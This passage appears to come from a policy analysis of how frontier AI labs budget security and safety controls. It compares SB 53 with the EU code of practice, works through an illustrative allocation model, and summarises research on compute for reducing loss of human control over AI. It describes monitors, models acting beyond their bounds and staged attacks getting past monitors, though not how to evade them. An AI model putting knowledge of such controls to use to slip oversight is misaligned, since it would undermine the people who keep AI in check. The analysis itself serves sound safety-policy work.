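The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which barely affects a ranking. Suppose a lab promises a control in its framework that costs $5 million a year, and dropping it carries a 50% chance of the full fine. The law then adds $500,000 to the loss that the control prevents, which raises the control's score by 0.1. The embarrassment of breaking a public promise might hurt the lab more than the fine. Since a lab has to follow whatever it publishes, the law also gives it a reason to promise little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

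The EU code is much more specific. It is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The table compares the two sets of rules, using the code's text from the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

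| Control | SB 53 | EU code, for companies that sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Not named | Limits on output from software that can reach unreleased weights |
| Access limits | Not named | Multi-factor authentication, and a check at least every six months of who and what can reach the weights |
| Hardening and patching | Not named | Regular updates and rules for removable media |
| Classifiers | Not named | An example of a suitable safety measure |
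| Staffed logging | Not named | Detection tools on all networks and devices, and a team that answers the alerts |
| Vetting | Not named | Background checks on anyone who has, or might get, access to unreleased weights |
| Evaluations | The company describes its approach and publishes summaries of the results | Required, usually with independent outside evaluators |
| State-proof facilities | Not named | Confidential computing "as appropriate" |

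A company that signs the code can replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and can phase measures in as its models become more capable. The security rules don't apply to a model that is weaker than one anybody can download. Each company also chooses which attackers to plan for, though it must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The code doesn't explicitly require it to withstand attacks by states.

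### A worked example

All figures in this example are assumptions. A lab expects to lose 100 units over the budget period if it adds no controls: 40 from outside intrusion, 20 from insiders, 25 from misuse by customers and 15 from models acting beyond their bounds. A unit could be $10 million. The table shows each control's cost and the percentage by which it reduces the loss from each source. The last column shows the loss each control would prevent on its own, divided by its cost.

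| Control | Cost | Outside | Insider | Misuse | Model | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% | 5.0 |
| Access limits | 4 | 20% | 40% | 0 | 10% | 4.4 |
| Hardening and patching | 4 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 20% | 3.8 |
| Staffed logging | 6 | 20% | 15% | 0 | 30% | 2.6 |
| Classifiers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 2.5 |
| Vetting | 5 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
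| Evaluations | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 15% | 1.0 |
| State-proof facilities | 40 | 60% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The percentages for evaluations assume that the lab acts on the results. Egress limits have the highest score, so the lab buys them first. They cut the outside loss from 40 to 32, the insider loss from 20 to 16 and the model loss from 15 to 12, which leaves a total loss of 85. The lab then recalculates the other scores from these lower losses and buys again.

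| Purchase | Score when bought | Total spent | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | 5.0 | 3 | 85.0 |
| Access limits | 3.5 | 7 | 71.0 |
| Classifiers | 2.5 | 13 | 56.0 |
| Hardening and patching | 2.5 | 17 | 46.2 |
| Staffed logging | 1.3 | 23 | 38.5 |
| Vetting | 0.4 | 28 | 36.5 |
| Evaluations | 0.4 | 33 | 34.6 |
| State-proof facilities | 0.3 | 73 | 24.2 |

Classifiers initially ranked fifth, but the lab buys them third because egress and access limits already prevent some of the losses that hardening and logging would prevent, while nothing bought so far reduces misuse.

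The first five purchases cost 23 units and remove more than 60% of the expected loss. The next 50 units of spending remove only another 14. If the lab counts only its own losses, it should stop after the fifth purchase, because each of the others prevents less than one unit of loss per unit of cost.

With a budget of 23, no other affordable combination does as well. The next best replaces logging with vetting and leaves an expected loss of 43.8. Buying in order works less well with a budget of 10. The lab would buy egress limits and access limits, have 3 left that it couldn't use, and still face an expected loss of 71. Buying access limits and classifiers instead would cost exactly 10 and leave an expected loss of 67.5. With a budget of 11, the lab could buy egress limits, access limits and hardening, which would lower the expected loss to 61.2.

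Legal requirements can raise the expected loss. Suppose the lab has 28 to spend and has signed the EU code. If it buys full versions of the six controls that the code requires (all except classifiers and state-proof facilities), it spends 27 and can't afford classifiers. Its expected loss is then 48.1, compared with 36.5 if it chose freely. The lab would probably look for more money, because the code also requires it to reduce misuse to an acceptable level. It could also start with a cheaper version of vetting, since the code requires background checks but not the most expensive kind.

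### When the threats change

The division of losses among the four routes is probably the least certain input. A lab that worries mostly about foreign states might put 70 of its 100 units on outside intrusion, while one that gives its own agents a lot of freedom might put 50 on models acting beyond their bounds.

| Expected loss (outside, insider, misuse, model) | First five purchases, in order | Loss left after spending 23 | Sixth purchase |
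|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 25, 15 | Egress, access, classifiers, hardening, logging | 38.5 | Vetting |
| 70, 15, 10, 5 | Egress, hardening, access, logging, classifiers | 37.2 | State-proof facilities |
| 20, 10, 20, 50 | Egress, hardening, logging, classifiers, access | 39.4 | Evaluations |

The same five controls come first in all three cases. Four of them act on several routes, so they often still cover a loss that moves from one route to another. Classifiers act on only one route, but they are the only control in the list that greatly reduces misuse. The sixth purchase depends on the threat, so a lab with a budget of 23 can act before it has settled which route is most dangerous, but a lab with 28 or more needs a better idea of which one is.

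These cases assume that ordinary controls work as well against a state as against a criminal, which overstates their effect against states. Suppose outside intrusion again accounts for 70 of the 100 units, but the attackers are so capable that every control except state-proof facilities cuts the outside loss by only a quarter as much as before. Hardening, for instance, now cuts it by 7.5% instead of 30%. Egress limits, access limits, hardening and classifiers are still the top four controls, but state-proof facilities rise to fifth, ahead of logging.

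The lab needs a budget of 57 to buy the facilities in that order, since the first four purchases cost 17 and the facilities cost 40. Its expected loss would then be 35.3. With a budget of only 23, it would buy logging instead of the facilities, and its expected loss would be 67.7. Buying all seven of the other controls, for 33, would only lower that to 65.4. So a lab that faces mainly state attackers can't make up for missing facilities by buying more of everything else.

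The assumed 60% cut in outside losses from the facilities depends on the basics being in place. A shielded building does little if anyone with a stolen password can copy the weights out of it. So with a budget of 40, the calculation is misleading when it favours buying the facilities alone, which would leave 53.5.

### Which figures have evidence behind them?

Few of the inputs rest on measurements, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

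| Input | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Division of losses among the routes | None beyond a few incidents and expert judgement |
| Effect of hardening and patching | Insurance and survey data from ordinary companies, mixed with the effect of general competence |
| Effect of access limits | One insurance ratio for all cyber claims, not for insider theft |
| Effect of staffed logging | Insurance claims and staged attacks |
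| Effect of classifiers | Tests of how hard they are to break, but not of how much harm they prevent |
| Effect of egress limits | Arithmetic on how long copying takes |
| Effect of vetting, evaluations and facilities | Cases and reasoning only |
| Costs | Measured for classifiers' computing power; rough for staff; almost nothing for facilities |

The cost of classifiers is one figure a lab could correct today. If a unit is $10 million, the earlier estimate of about $10 million a year in computing comes to about 1 unit. Even with another 2 units for reviewers and development, the total would be about 3 units, half the assumed 6, and classifiers would tie with egress limits for first place. The assumed cost of facilities is probably too low. If facilities added $3 billion to the price of a data centre, as in the earlier illustration, they would cost 300 units instead of 40, and their score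 at the start would be 0.1.

Some errors in the estimates would not change what the lab buys. Logging would remain the fifth purchase even if it cost 15 instead of 6. Vetting would replace logging only if it cut insider losses by about two-thirds instead of a quarter. The five leading controls would still lead even if they all worked only half as well as assumed and the other three worked as well as assumed.

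The remaining expected loss is much less certain. If those five effects were half as large, a lab that spent 23 would have a remaining expected loss of 65 instead of 38.5. A lab can therefore be fairly confident that it is buying the right controls without knowing whether they make it safe enough. It should be cautious about quoting the remaining loss to a regulator or its board.

### Computing power as the budget

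A lab also has a limited number of chips and can't quickly buy more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, November 2026) models how a lab should divide them. It starts with a lab that uses 50% of its computing power for developing stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The paper's model covers the 18 months from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything.

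The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. It grows as models become more capable, and safety research reduces it. The model represents the monthly danger as

danger = (danger from the current model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, so the lab should do more of its extra safety research near the start.

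Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for instance by studying models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share that safety research receives:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

Raising the share of computing power used for this research from 5% to 14.8% nearly triples the computing power it gets but makes learning only 36% faster. In the main example, such an increase means customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Doing more of this research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance is lower to begin with.

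The lab could instead take the computing power from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also delays the better models. Once the lab finishes developing those models, it no longer needs chips for capability research. If customers can use all of those chips at once, the delay is expensive, and taking computing power from customers costs less. This holds as long as customers would end up with more than about 64% of all computing power. If they can't use the extra chips, taking computing power from research costs less.

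The answer also changes if capability research uses more than about 64% of the lab's computing power at the start. Gan notes that in Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the budget should come from capability research. This conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the paper elsewhere puts paying customers' share at no more than 27–38%. At the upper end, the share for other uses could be as low as 62%, which is below the threshold, and some of it goes to safety research and other work besides capability research.

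The catastrophe figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements. The starting figure of 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The same example puts the chance at 40% under rules that require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. To set the strength of safety research, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would also lower the chance from 75% to 40%. The paper covers only loss of control, so it doesn't address classifiers or insiders. Unlike safety research, a monitor protects a lab only while the monitor is running, so the case for spending early doesn't apply to monitors.

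A lab can still use the paper's method of valuing chips by what customers lose without them. In the model, the value of a service grows with the square root of the computing power it uses. Moving 1% of all computing power from customers to monitoring would cut the customers' share from 45% to 44% and reduce the value of their services by about 1.1%. The lab can compare that loss with the harm the monitoring would prevent.

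### Fixing the risk instead of the budget

So far the budget has been fixed and the remaining risk has depended on it. A lab can also do the opposite, by setting a ceiling on the risk and spending whatever it takes to stay below it. In the worked example, with the original losses, each ceiling has a minimum price:

| Highest acceptable loss | Cheapest way to meet it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Egress, access, hardening and classifiers | 17 |
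| 40 | The same, plus logging | 23 |
| 35 | Everything except the facilities | 33 |
| 30 | The five leading controls and the facilities | 63 |
| 25 | Everything | 73 |
| 20 | Not possible with these controls | – |

Lowering the ceiling from 35 to 30 nearly doubles the cost, because the lab has to buy the facilities. To meet a ceiling of 20, the lab would have to find new controls or decide not to build or release the model. A lab working to a fixed budget can overlook that choice, because once it has spent the money it can proceed regardless of how much risk remains.

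The EU code contains a ceiling of this kind. A company that signs it may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add protections, restrict the release or withdraw the model. The code also requires management to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no amount. The weakness is that each company defines acceptable risk for itself. It has to justify its definition to the EU's AI Office, but it could still choose a limit it can meet with its existing budget.

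A limit set by someone else would prevent this. The AI Futures Project suggests capping existential risk at 1% per company per month and having outside assessors judge whether a company stays below the cap. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion to the paper on computing power, asks whether a lab could meet a limit close to this without falling more than 12 months behind its normal schedule. A longer delay might let a rival overtake it.

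In the example, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Reducing the danger 57-fold means halving it about 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the lab's chips on safety research, the research takes about 17 months. The whole programme can last at most 30 months, the normal 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, it would take more than 34 months by itself, and the lab couldn't keep both promises.

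One way to keep both is to do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. The supply of chips doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that starts a year late can develop models at the originally planned speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest can go to safety research. When safety research is barely productive enough for this plan to work, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But customers lose 13% of the value of the lab's services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. A company that sold nothing for two years would need outside funding. If safety research is as productive as the main example assumes, customers could lose as little as 4.1% under this kind of plan, with only 7.5 months of safety research at the start.

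A lab can commit to a ceiling on risk or to spending a fixed share of its computing power on safety research. If that research turns out to be weak, a lab with a ceiling has to delay for an unknown time, while a lab with a fixed share keeps to its schedule and accepts an unknown amount of extra risk. The ceiling is in principle the better commitment for harm that nobody can undo.

Nobody can measure a monthly risk of 1%. Assessors can count chips much more easily, although they may struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Monthly risk also accumulates, so a lab that stayed at exactly 1% a month for 30 months would have a 26% chance of catastrophe. For now, a lab could set ceilings on things it can count, such as how many people can copy the weights or how often staged attacks get past its monitors, and stop any project that exceeds one.

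### Do labs spend too little?

Neuberger, the former US security official, thinks the labs' spending doesn't match the risks they describe. Mehta reports that she said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The published accounts of her remarks contain no spending figures, so they don't show how large she thinks the gap is.

The available figures mostly concern safety research rather than security. Gan collects several of them:

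- In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI.
- In one week of 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing.
- A group of leading researchers proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.
- The AI Futures Project suggests a minimum of 25% of all computing power for safety research that labs publish.

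These percentages have different bases, so they can't be compared directly. If all computing power not used to serve paying customers counted as research, Anthropic's 6% would be about 4% of its total computing power, far below the suggested 25%. That estimate relies on one week of data, which may not be typical. None of the figures includes guards, access controls or network monitoring. The clearest public number for security is Jeffrey's count of a few dozen people on Anthropic's team in early 2024, which is too old to settle the argument.

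Even without a current figure, a mismatch is plausible because labs describe risks to everyone but have a financial reason to budget only for their own losses. In the worked example, a lab that correctly calculates its own losses and counts nothing else stops spending at 23. If the harm to everyone is at least four times the lab's own loss on each route, every control in the list is worth buying, and the public would want a budget of 73, more than three times as much.

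A low security budget doesn't prove neglect, however. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who rated both companies below SL3, said better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting what staff can see. Much of the burden would be slower research, which a security budget doesn't count. She also wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which a lab can't simply buy. Until the government provides that help, a higher budget might buy less protection than Neuberger expects.

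If a government required labs to do more, a minimum level of spending would be the easiest rule to check but a poor way to reduce risk. In the example, a lab that spent 40 on state-proof facilities and nothing else would have an expected loss of 70, compared with 38.5 for a lab that spent 23 on the five leading controls. A rule that required those five controls and tested whether they worked would reduce risk more and cost less.
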